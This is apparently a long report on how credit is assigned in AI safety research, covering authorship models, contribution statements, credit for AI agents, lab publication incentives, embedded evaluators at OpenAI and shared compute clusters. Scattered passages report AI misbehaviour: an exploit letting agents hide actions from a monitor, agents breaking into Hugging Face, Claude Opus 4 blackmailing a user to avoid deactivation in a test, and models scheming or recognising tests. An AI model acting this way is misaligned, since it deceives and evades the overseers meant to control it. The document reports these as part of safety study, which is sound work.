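By the same arithmetic, a more informative byline could lead more pairs to publish together. If authors who each did at least 40% of the work could mark themselves as equal contributors, 60% of pairs would publish together. If they could publish an exact account of who did what, and readers believed it, every pair would, because each author would get a fifth more credit than their own work would earn alone. Handfield and Zollman suggest both options as extensions but didn't model them.

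They compared the two basic rules across many expected divisions of work and many values of ĉ, including the 1% and 5% used in their main illustrations. Ordering by contribution usually led to fewer failures and less lost value. The fixed order did slightly better in some cases where readers expected very unequal contributions and collaboration added a moderate or large amount. When collaboration added a great deal, almost nobody withdrew under either rule.

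Handfield and Zollman did not use data on real collaborations to get these results, and they call their approach "very preliminary". An older model by Engers and colleagues, of how hard co-authors work once they have teamed up, also favours ordering by contribution. That adds some support, but both models cover only two authors. When a paper has twenty authors, readers learn little from the middle of the byline, whichever rule the field uses.

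Withdrawing is also a poor option in some safety projects. The university team could not publish alone using the laboratory's confidential logs, and the laboratory employee may not be allowed to publish at all. People in that position who expect too little credit are more likely to turn down the project, or to do the minimum once they join.

### Promising a place on the paper

In a mentored fellowship, the senior researcher often decides whether the junior one becomes a co-author. In Gans and Murray's model of this decision, a "pioneer", such as the head of a laboratory, does the first stage of a project, and a "follower", such as a student, does the second. Each stage is either routine or exceptional, and effort raises the chance that it is exceptional. The paper has a high value if both stages are exceptional, a lower value if only one is, and no value if neither is. Readers can judge the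 paper's quality, but if only one stage was exceptional, they can't tell which.

The pioneer can offer co-authorship before the work starts, after the first stage or at the end. The pioneer may commit to it in advance if exceptional work by one researcher makes exceptional work by the other more valuable. If one researcher's contribution can largely replace the other's, the pioneer prefers not to collaborate.

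Gans and Murray find that the best arrangement for both the pioneer and the follower is for the pioneer to promise co-authorship only if the follower's work turns out to be exceptional. This gives the follower a strong reason to work hard. Readers who know the rule can also infer from the follower's name that the work was exceptional, which makes being named more valuable. But once the work is done, the pioneer gains by breaking the promise.

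A fellowship programme could make such a promise more credible by having mentors and fellows write down the conditions for authorship at the start, and by settling disputes itself. The arrangement is still harsh on fellows, because someone who does months of competent but routine work gets no credit, and luck partly determines what counts as exceptional. A fellow who needs to show the work in a job application would at least want a line in a contribution statement.

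If the pioneer can't make a credible promise, the two can publish separately. The pioneer publishes the first stage, and the follower then publishes a paper that cites it. This can motivate the follower just as well if editors can tell who contributed what and make sure the follower cites the pioneer.

*Credit History* (Gans and Murray, 2015) gives an example from mathematics. In April 2013 Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer, submitted a proof that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most 70 million apart. He published without waiting to improve the bound. Other mathematicians, working separately, brought it down to just under 400,000. In June Terence Tao proposed an open online collaboration in which participants shared every conjecture and failed attempt, and about a month later the bound was 5,414. Each improvement made Zhang's original step look more important.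 Nobody could doubt what he had contributed because he had published a complete proof, but a researcher who shares only part of an idea has less protection.

### Who loses when readers have to guess

Readers who can't tell who did the work may fall back on stereotypes. *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues, 2020) examined tenure decisions for academic economists. Men with similar records were about equally likely to get tenure whether they wrote alone or with others, while women were less likely to get it the more they co-authored.

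Tenure records can't rule out every other explanation, such as differences in the projects that men and women join. Sarsons and colleagues therefore ran two experiments without those confounding factors and again found bias in how people assigned credit. They concluded that gender and stereotypes best explain the combined results. The effect may differ in size in AI safety, where employers may know candidates personally or look at their code. But the field has good reason to worry about it, because it does much of its work in teams and hires many people early in their careers.

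The finding also complicates the case for giving every author full credit, because a committee may say it does this and still attribute a joint paper to the author who best fits its idea of a scientist. Stating what each author did leaves the committee less to guess.

### What contribution statements record

The most widely used format for contribution statements is the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), which divides research into 14 roles, such as conceptualisation, software, supervision and funding acquisition. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (Solen, Willett and McNutt, 2026) cites an estimate that about 850,000 publications from 2024 used these roles, or 22.5% of those with full text in a large database.

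Solen and colleagues asked 21 researchers who study data visualisation and human-computer interaction to describe who had done what on one of their recent papers, first in their own words and then with CRediT. Some found the list a useful reminder of work they would have forgotten, while others thought it too detailed or too broad. CRediT has no clear place for designing a study, getting ethical approval or recruiting participants. Its "visualization" role confused visualisation researchers because it refers to making the figures for a paper.

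The sample came mostly from one author's recent collaborators and their contacts, so it shows a range of opinions but not how common each one is. Some participants worried a great deal about anonymity, and Solen and colleagues did not release the answers because co-authors might discover that they disagreed about who had done the work. They recommend that publication venues offer templates for the statements and exclude them from page limits, but not make them compulsory. Handfield and Zollman similarly worry that authors might fill in compulsory statements only to satisfy the rule.

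AI safety papers vary a lot in how much they disclose:

- **Names and affiliations.** For a position paper, readers care about who signed as well as who wrote it. The byline of Chan and colleagues' paper on automated AI research shows that people at rival companies were willing to put their names to the same document, but not who drafted it.
- **Groups.** The contributor groups in the 2026 Singapore agenda let readers pick out the people who coordinated the writing, but don't show who proposed which research priority.
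- **Individual tasks.** Kirgis and colleagues name 17 people in their contribution statement and divide them into a core team, log analysts and collaborators. They also specify who drafted the paper and who reviewed the agents' work.

Kirgis and colleagues' statement helps readers evaluate both the findings and the authors. Four reviewers of the agents' papers had written the original papers the agents were trying to match. These reviewers knew the subject unusually well but had a personal stake in the comparison. The statement is less informative about the seven log analysts because it describes them all the same way, even though one may have read ten logs and another a thousand.

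Some papers from AI laboratories instead mark the names of "core contributors". This distinguishes a few people in a long byline, but it solves only part of the engineer's problem, because a fellow who ran every experiment and a manager who chose the topic can receive the same mark.

Much safety work doesn't fit into any single paper. Engineers who build and maintain the software used to test AI models may support dozens of papers without being named on any. CRediT's software role covers writing and testing code, but it helps only the people the authors choose to name. Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, have no CRediT role of their own. Their best findings may be too dangerous to publish, and when they find nothing there may be little to write about, even though the search was useful.

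A post on a research forum establishes who had an idea and when, and people in the field can read it within hours, but an immigration officer or a university hiring committee may not know how to evaluate it. If a later paper develops the idea and cites only other papers, the person who posted it is missing from the record that such readers check. The later paper could easily prevent this by citing the post or describing the poster's role in its contribution statement.

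### Research done by AI agents

Most of these conventions rest on the assumption that only people do research. Kirgis and colleagues used AI for coding, copyediting, analysing logs and formatting their paper, and disclosed these uses separately from the human contributions. Agents can now do much more. *AICID* (2026), which proposes unique identifiers for AI contributors, cites Project Rachel, an AI entity that published more than a dozen papers and received citations and an invitation to review someone else's work.

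Major publishers don't accept AI systems as authors, usually on the grounds that an AI system can't take responsibility for a paper. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) agrees with this reason but argues that the rule leaves a gap in how people are credited. Those who oversee agents, write their instructions or set limits on what they may do have no established way to claim credit for that work, and most of the recognition could go to a few others.

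*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes a more generous view of the agents. It proposes that an AI system should receive substantial credit if it produced the essential hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof and the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. Legal responsibility would remain a separate matter. To check a claim to credit, researchers would have to keep the prompts, intermediate hypotheses, model outputs and a record of every human intervention.

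*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that credit should go to whoever could not have been replaced, and that authorship should stay with the human until agents can question their own approach and defend their answers. It bases this on a case in which an agent built scientific software under a physicist's supervision. The agent spent far more time on the project and did most of the implementation and debugging, but the physicist made all the decisive judgements, including redesigning the software, rejecting a faulty patch and identifying the correct formula.

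Both proposals rely on much the same test, which is whether the result would have happened without a given contributor. The test becomes unreliable when several contributions are necessary or when substitutes are easy to find. If three steps are all essential, each contributor can claim the whole result. If two AI models could each have written the crucial proof, neither was irreplaceable, even though the researchers needed one of them. Similarly, another competent engineer could probably have built the detector's test software, but that is a poor reason to deny credit to the one who did.

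Another approach is to describe the work without calculating shares. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose this for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They want authors to disclose how AI took part in four stages:

1. Formulating the problem, which a human may have supplied in full, an AI may have refined, or an AI may have originated.
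2. Finding the solution, through a single prompt, a long exchange with researchers, or an automated search by agents.
3. Verifying it, with separate entries for the reasoning and for any computer calculations.
4. Explaining it, in a text that people wrote, that AI wrote, or that people revised from an AI draft.

Tian and Narayanan distinguish a step's origin from its verification. If an AI supplies a key step and the authors check it carefully, the step is verified but still came from the AI. A result is also only as reliable as its least reliable necessary part. A perfect calculation doesn't establish a theorem if nobody has checked the argument connecting them.

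They reject percentages because each party's share depends on what one measures. In the physicist's project, for example, the agent did most of the work by time but made none of the decisive judgements. A single figure would hide that an agent can do most of the work and still need an expert to stop it from going wrong, which readers of a safety paper would want to know.

Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, want to measure credit more quantitatively. In their scheme, a computer record would track each contribution by humans and agents, and a program would use it to divide any royalties. One payment might go to whoever supplied the data, another to the developer of the underlying AI model, and the largest to the human expert who directed the agent. Tomašev and colleagues all work at Google DeepMind, which develops such models. They acknowledge that it may not be feasible to calculate each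 contributor's exact effect, a difficulty that also affects averaging methods such as the Shapley value.

*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that keeps similar records for individual tasks. Each record links whoever did the task to the output, the evidence behind it, the result of an audit and a note of the credit earned. Guo and colleagues used the system to organise the production of a paper. This shows that the system can create such records, but not that the records lead to fairer credit. The paper has 18 authors from seven institutions, and its title page marks only the corresponding author.

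Someone still has to answer for what the agents did. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that papers declare which kinds of work involved AI and name a human responsible for checking each contribution. Kirgis and colleagues already disclose the kinds of work, but say only that "we" verified the outputs. Naming the checker would be a small addition to a safety paper. If an agent made a mistake writing the code that scores a model's behaviour, readers would know whom to ask, and the checker would have had a stronger reason to look closely.

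Such a change would also credit work that may soon matter more. Tian and Narayanan expect that as results become easier to generate, being first to a discovery may count for less, and formulating problems, verifying answers and explaining them may count for more. Senior researchers are likely to find this shift easier, since they already choose the problems and judge the results.

Fellows and students have usually earned their first byline by writing the code and running the experiments while a mentor steers. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, the physicist's role resembled that of an adviser, and the agent's resembled that of a graduate student. If agents take over the coding and experiments, junior researchers will need another way to earn their first credit. A named role for checking the agents' output is one of the few obvious candidates.

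## What a laboratory gains and loses by releasing safety findings

Researchers at a company get public credit for a safety finding only if their employer lets them publish it. A fair author order doesn't help someone whose work stays in an internal document.

Companies sometimes publish awkward discoveries. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that OpenAI first gave to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and published its account. Readers learned that the tests had a gap, but also that OpenAI had noticed it and acted.

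### One finding, from discovery to release

Suppose a laboratory has a monitor, a program that checks what its AI agents do. A researcher there finds that the monitor misses everything an agent runs in the background. She also develops a training method that makes agents less likely to hide their actions. The blind spot is a flaw in one company's system, but the training method could help every developer.

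In 2026, outside evaluators found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| Step | Gains for the laboratory | Costs for the laboratory | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A flaw it can now repair | Staff time for the repair | Thanks from colleagues |
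| Internal review | Fewer errors and leaks | More staff time | A better paper, or a long wait |
| Full release | Recruits, trust, influence on standards, outside checking | Help to rivals and attackers, embarrassment, legal exposure | A paper that others can cite and test |
| Partial release | Some trust and influence | Smaller risks, but suspicion about what is missing | A weaker paper |
| Retention | A possible lead over rivals | No outside checking, and more embarrassment if the finding leaks | Nothing to show another employer |

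The company gets much of its benefit early, when it repairs the monitor, while the researcher gets most of hers at the end, if there is a paper. In the sharing inequality from earlier, b has already arrived, and only the researcher is still counting heavily on r.

Internal review matters more to a researcher than to her manager. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a participant in the mentored research programme MATS, collects accounts of these reviews at three companies. A lead researcher at Anthropic told its author that staff are "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. At Google DeepMind, the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. A six-month delay may do the company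 little harm, but in that time another team could publish the same training method, and a researcher on a short contract could be looking for work without a publication to show employers.

OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help to validate its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust. Publishing a safety paper can bring a company similar checks from people it never hired. It can also influence standards, because other developers and regulators may adopt a published test. A company that lets its staff publish should also find it easier to recruit researchers who care about their public record. But it is hard to count the recruits or customers that one safety paper brings in, while a reviewer deciding whether to approve the paper can easily imagine a bad headline or a lawsuit.

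Lawsuits are a real possibility. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". A paper about a faulty monitor could help a plaintiff show that a company's safeguards were weak. Keeping the paper private doesn't remove this risk, since a court may order the company to hand over internal documents. If the company knew about the fault but neither fixed nor disclosed it, that could look worse than the fault itself.

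The risk from attackers is easier to manage. The laboratory can repair the monitor before publishing, although other companies may have the same blind spot and need a private warning. It could also publish the training method without the details of the flaw. The researcher would still get a paper, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether the method solves the problem she discovered.

Her position would be weaker if the training method had failed. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the essay's author that it is "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. Yet other developers might need to know about an unsolved problem more urgently, because they may be relying on monitors with the same fault. Even a method that works can be awkward to publish if it is too expensive to use, because critics would ask why the company didn't adopt the safer option.

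### How much stays inside

The essay's author is confident that frontier laboratories keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why. The evidence is mostly testimony from a handful of current and former employees, some anonymous.

Accounts of how freely OpenAI publishes its safety research seem to conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on existential risk is published, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, also a former employee, remembered pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. Another former employee said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

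French-Owen and Gao could both be right. French-Owen wrote that most of the safety staff he saw worked on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Gao was talking about a much smaller body of work. If OpenAI published nearly all of the theoretical research and little of the practical engineering, most of its safety work would still be unpublished.

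Counting a company's papers by topic doesn't show how much of its research it withholds. A company that publishes ten papers on how models represent ideas and one on monitoring agents may do little work on monitoring, or it may keep most of that work private. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many monitoring projects the company finished, and no public count includes the unpublished ones.

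The essay acknowledges that ordinary explanations may account for most of the missing papers. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model, and companies may hold anything published under their name to a high standard. A small improvement to a known filter can be valuable in a product but not interest conference reviewers. Some results would help attackers, and others might cause false alarm if published before anyone has checked them. Another worry is that future models will learn bad behaviour from research about it.

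A less innocent reason to withhold safety findings is competition. A company might want customers to see it as the only safe supplier, or might keep its methods until a new law makes them more valuable. The best evidence comes from self-driving cars. In an April 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry and found that companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee called data "the new gold". These companies have a stronger reason to withhold safety knowledge than AI laboratories do, because they must show that their cars are safe before putting them on the road. AI companies face no such general requirement, so safety knowledge gives them less of a head start.

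The essay suggests publishing early results as short research notes, which don't need the polish of a paper. These notes would help show why a company doesn't release more of its findings. A company that adopted them should start releasing much more if time is the main obstacle, but they would make little difference if it is worried about rivals.

Secrecy harms people outside the companies, whatever the reason for it. University researchers have to guess what the laboratories are already studying. They may repeat finished work, or avoid an obvious problem because they assume a laboratory with more money must have solved it. Private exchange between companies doesn't help them, and may not cover methods like the one in the example. The essay notes that the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, as publicly described, does not appear to include techniques for making models safer.

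### A model of market incentives

A company has to produce a safety finding before it can decide whether to publish it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026), Tsoy examines how much profit-seeking companies would spend on safety without regard for credit. In the model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use the same chatbot, which might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

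The provider and the firms make their decisions in order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much extra safety training to do for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and consumer demand sets the prices.

More training data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. Each firm's cost per unit is

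c = a + b/nᵝ

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of imperfect safety training, n is the effective amount of safety data, and β measures how quickly the model learns. (This b is not the b in the sharing inequality.) With β = 0.5, a firm needs four times as much data to halve the extra cost. The provider's training helps all the firms, while a firm's own training helps only that firm.

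Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of their industry as a whole. The formula for profits shows why. Suppose two firms sell similar products (0.8 on a scale of substitutability from 0 to 1) in a market of 1,000 consumers, and each has a unit cost of 0.4, including accidents and fees. One of them makes a safety finding that cuts this cost to 0.3. Tsoy doesn't model publication, but the same formula also gives the profits if the firm publishes the finding and its rival adopts it:

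| | Firm with the finding | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 46 | 46 | 92 |
| The firm keeps it | 75 | 36 | 111 |
| The firm publishes it | 62.5 | 62.5 | 125 |

If the firm keeps the finding to itself, it gains 29, but the industry as a whole gains 19 because the rival loses 10. The firm would therefore pay up to 29 for research worth only 19 to the industry. Publishing would produce the highest total profit, but the firm's own gain would fall from 29 to 16.5. The firm would need at least 12.5 worth of recruits, trust or other benefits to make up for this.

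Frontier laboratories are closer to the provider in the model, and Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little. Suppose extra safety training would cost the provider 10 and raise its customers' profits by 16. If bargaining gives it half of that increase, the provider recovers only 8 and skips the training.

Tsoy also considers minimum safety rules. These raise investment in the model, whether they apply to the provider or the firms, but strict rules reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues, who modeled one provider and one firm, had earlier found that weak rules could reduce safety. Tsoy does not find that effect and attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

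The model covers toxic language and bad advice better than escaped agents. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and, in the main version, assumes that accidents damage the firms' reputations but not the provider's. But the public blamed OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The main version also has only one provider, so it can't show how competition between laboratories affects what they spend or share.

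### Rivals testing each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, according to OpenAI. Both published their results in August, each describing the other's failures. In an interview relayed by OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba raised the broader question of how the industry sets a standard for safety despite the "war for talent, users, and the best products".

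Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and ran the same tests on two of its own. It had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because Anthropic's tools didn't work well with that model. It also left out any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning. Anthropic's staff had more access to and experience with their own models, so they reported broad impressions of how the models behaved and did not try to rank them precisely.

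The companies exchanged results before they published. An early look lets each company correct mistakes, but also argue for gentler wording. A company still loses some control when a competitor writes the report. In the earlier example, the laboratory could reject its own researcher's paper about the monitor, but if a rival had discovered the flaw, it could have objected to the rival's paper without being able to block it.

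The exercise covered only publicly available models. That made it easier to agree to, since neither company had to reveal an unreleased product, but it left out models that companies were still training or using only internally.

### Embedded assessors and what they may publish

Outsiders have usually needed permission to write about unreleased models. OpenAI described its terms in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Evaluators who independently tested a released model could publish freely. Those who took part in testing before release needed OpenAI's approval to publish those results, and OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

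An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose contract gives them access to a laboratory's internal models, systems or staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, and some of the worst risks may come from models that only the company's own staff use. Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, therefore asked for the same access an employee has.

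METR and Redwood Research each embedded one researcher at OpenAI in a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found the monitoring exploit mentioned earlier. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors:

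- Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks successfully.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
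- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in his newsletter, thezvi. The table compares them with the earlier arrangements:

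| Work at OpenAI | What outsiders may publish | What OpenAI controls | Can outsiders discuss the redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release (2025 terms) | Results that OpenAI approves | The final content of system cards | Not stated |
| METR and Redwood's monitor review | A broad summary | Redaction of sensitive information | No |
| Apollo's assessment | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |
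| Transluce's assessment | A report on released models only | Redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The last column makes a big difference to readers. If Apollo concludes that a safeguard works but OpenAI removes half the evidence, Apollo can warn readers how far to trust the conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions in their summary, so its readers cannot allow for what was removed.

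Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning from a monitor. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. It also gives the company a veto over testimony that Apollo can't corroborate, which is likely to include some of the most critical testimony.

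Other limits make corroboration harder. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them. An engineer with a complaint about a manager might reasonably keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might have found a record of the ignored warning.

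Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. Apollo has argued that some of the worst risks come from internal use, so Transluce's public report could leave out the most important findings. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it.

Critics say all this falls well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can investigate and gives each of them different terms. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had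 proposed.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz worries that the firings will make other employees more cautious with the assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

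OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. AI companies also worry that an assessor's staff could take secrets to a rival. This is a fair reason to screen those staff, but a weaker reason to restrict whom they talk to.

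The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. But the new terms are much better for the public than those OpenAI described in 2025, because two of the assessors control their own reports and can explain what is missing from them. The new terms also allow more time. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records.

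As an assessor, Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, which reduces the pressure to please the company. But it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, which OpenAI might be less willing to grant after a harsh report. Being too timid would damage Transluce's reputation with everyone else. Transluce has promised to report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will be able to judge some of this for themselves.

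### Safety research as advertising

If companies publish safety research partly to gain trust, readers may wonder whether it is just advertising. OpenAI's report on its exchange with Anthropic, for instance, also mentioned "substantial improvements" in several areas in its newer model, GPT-5. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) discussed a competition with a $500,000 prize pool for finding new flaws in two OpenAI models. She praised the company for inviting outsiders but asked whether such exercises examine risk or mainly satisfy outside demands for accountability. It was also unclear what OpenAI had done about flaws that were already known.

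Alarming results can attract attention too. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on studies of scheming, where a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The institute found that many of these studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and exaggerated their results. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, said the report showed that such tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines".

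His main example was an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being deactivated. The researchers had deliberately blocked the model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like. The experiment shows that the model can behave this way under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use, and many headlines left out that distinction.

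A company that wants good publicity can still produce a useful finding. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company and Apollo reported that several leading models, including OpenAI's own, sometimes withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. After they trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting, the rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

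These figures make OpenAI look good, since they show that it found a problem and greatly reduced it. But other laboratories can try the same training whatever OpenAI's motives were. OpenAI and Apollo also reported that rare, serious failures remained, and that the models might have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests. The second point casts doubt on the main result, so a company seeking only publicity would have had little reason to include it.

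A laboratory's desire for a good reputation probably distorts which findings it publishes more than the findings themselves. Other researchers can repeat a published experiment or notice that it had no control group, so a laboratory that exaggerates its results risks embarrassment, but they cannot criticise an experiment that the laboratory never released. If OpenAI had tried five training methods and published only the one that worked, its figures for that method could be accurate, and another laboratory might still waste months on the other four.

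## Shared compute: acknowledgements, usage reports and output counts

Outside researchers who want to repeat a laboratory's experiment, or try methods it left out, often need more GPUs than their university can spare. Because a GPU-hour lent to one project can't be used by another, the lender wants to know what a team did with its hours before lending it more.

Lenders also have few ways to earn credit. Keeping machines running rarely makes someone an author of the research done on them, so a lender usually gets a line in the acknowledgements at best. To show its own donors that the machines were worth buying, it has to find and count those acknowledgements. Compute programmes have rules about proposals, progress reports and acknowledgements for both purposes, but they differ considerably in which rules they enforce.

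### One allocation at the Center for AI Safety

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cluster had 256 A100 GPUs, which are older Nvidia chips. The center's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 32 machines with eight GPUs each. The GPUs would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year if they ran continuously.

Getting access has been difficult. In April 2025, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was taking no applications, and its form was meant mainly for professors, according to its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. By September, CAIS accepted new outside applications only from researchers who already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. This saves CAIS some of the work of judging applicants, but researchers whom Schmidt Sciences has turned down can't apply to CAIS instead.

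Suppose the professor who leads the detector project has such a grant and applies. The proposal must first fit the cluster's scope. The Center for AI Safety excludes work that improves general capabilities, such as accuracy or reasoning on typical tasks. It also excludes work that makes models safer only by making them more capable. A detector that learns to recognise unauthorised actions should qualify. A project that trains agents to understand complicated instructions probably wouldn't, even if those agents overstepped their instructions less often.

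CAIS's own research helps to explain the rule. *Safetywashing*, a paper the Center for AI Safety (2024) summarised in its review of the year, found that many safety benchmarks mostly track a model's general capabilities and training compute. Companies already have a commercial reason to raise such scores, so free GPUs would add little.

The boundary is hard to draw in advance, though. One paper CAIS lists as supported by the cluster shows that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically learn that "B is A". This surprising failure matters for safety, but fixing it will also make a model more capable. Another paper uses machine learning to detect Android malware, which protects phones but doesn't obviously make machine learning safer. CAIS will consider unusual topics if applicants can justify their effect on safety, so a lot depends on the judgement of its staff.

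Once staff approve the detector, the professor can add up to four collaborators, or more with permission. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reviews projects in early February, June and October, just after the submission deadlines of three major machine learning conferences. A team can ask for access until the next review or the one after, roughly four or eight months. It needs a new approval for any new idea in the meantime. CAIS suspends people, temporarily or permanently, for using the cluster for anything outside the approved research.

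The team has no fixed budget of GPU-hours, but the hours it uses lower its priority in the queue. According to the Center for AI Safety, a job's priority depends on its size, how long it has waited and how much its group has used recently compared with other groups. A team that requests 16 GPUs for a job that needs eight will therefore wait longer next time. Jobs also stop after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run.

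At each review, the professor must send an update on the research or the team loses access. Thanking the provider is optional. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) asks authors to state that its cluster supported the research and to add a disclaimer that the opinions are their own. The disclaimer keeps CAIS from seeming to endorse every paper, which is useful because CAIS also lobbies for AI legislation.

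CAIS can get some credit even if authors forget to thank it. By using the cluster, they agree that CAIS may feature their group or paper on its website, as long as it makes clear that it only supported the work. The compulsory updates also give CAIS a chance to hear about papers that don't mention it.

When the initial period ends, the team can apply to extend the project or propose a new one. CAIS considers the strength of the proposal and the team's previous research output on the cluster, but it does not define "output", so a cautious professor may well assume that it means papers.

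### Requests and conditions elsewhere

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot gives researchers access to computers from government and private partners. According to the pilot's instructions, its first call for proposals gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Applicants had to describe the project in three pages and say where they planned to publish.

By September 2025, researchers could apply at any time. According to a NAIRR Pilot (2025) presentation, at least two reviewers assess each proposal, and a committee with a representative from every resource provider then matches successful proposals to machines. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners. The detector team might want this if one of those partners competed with the laboratory that supplied the team's logs.

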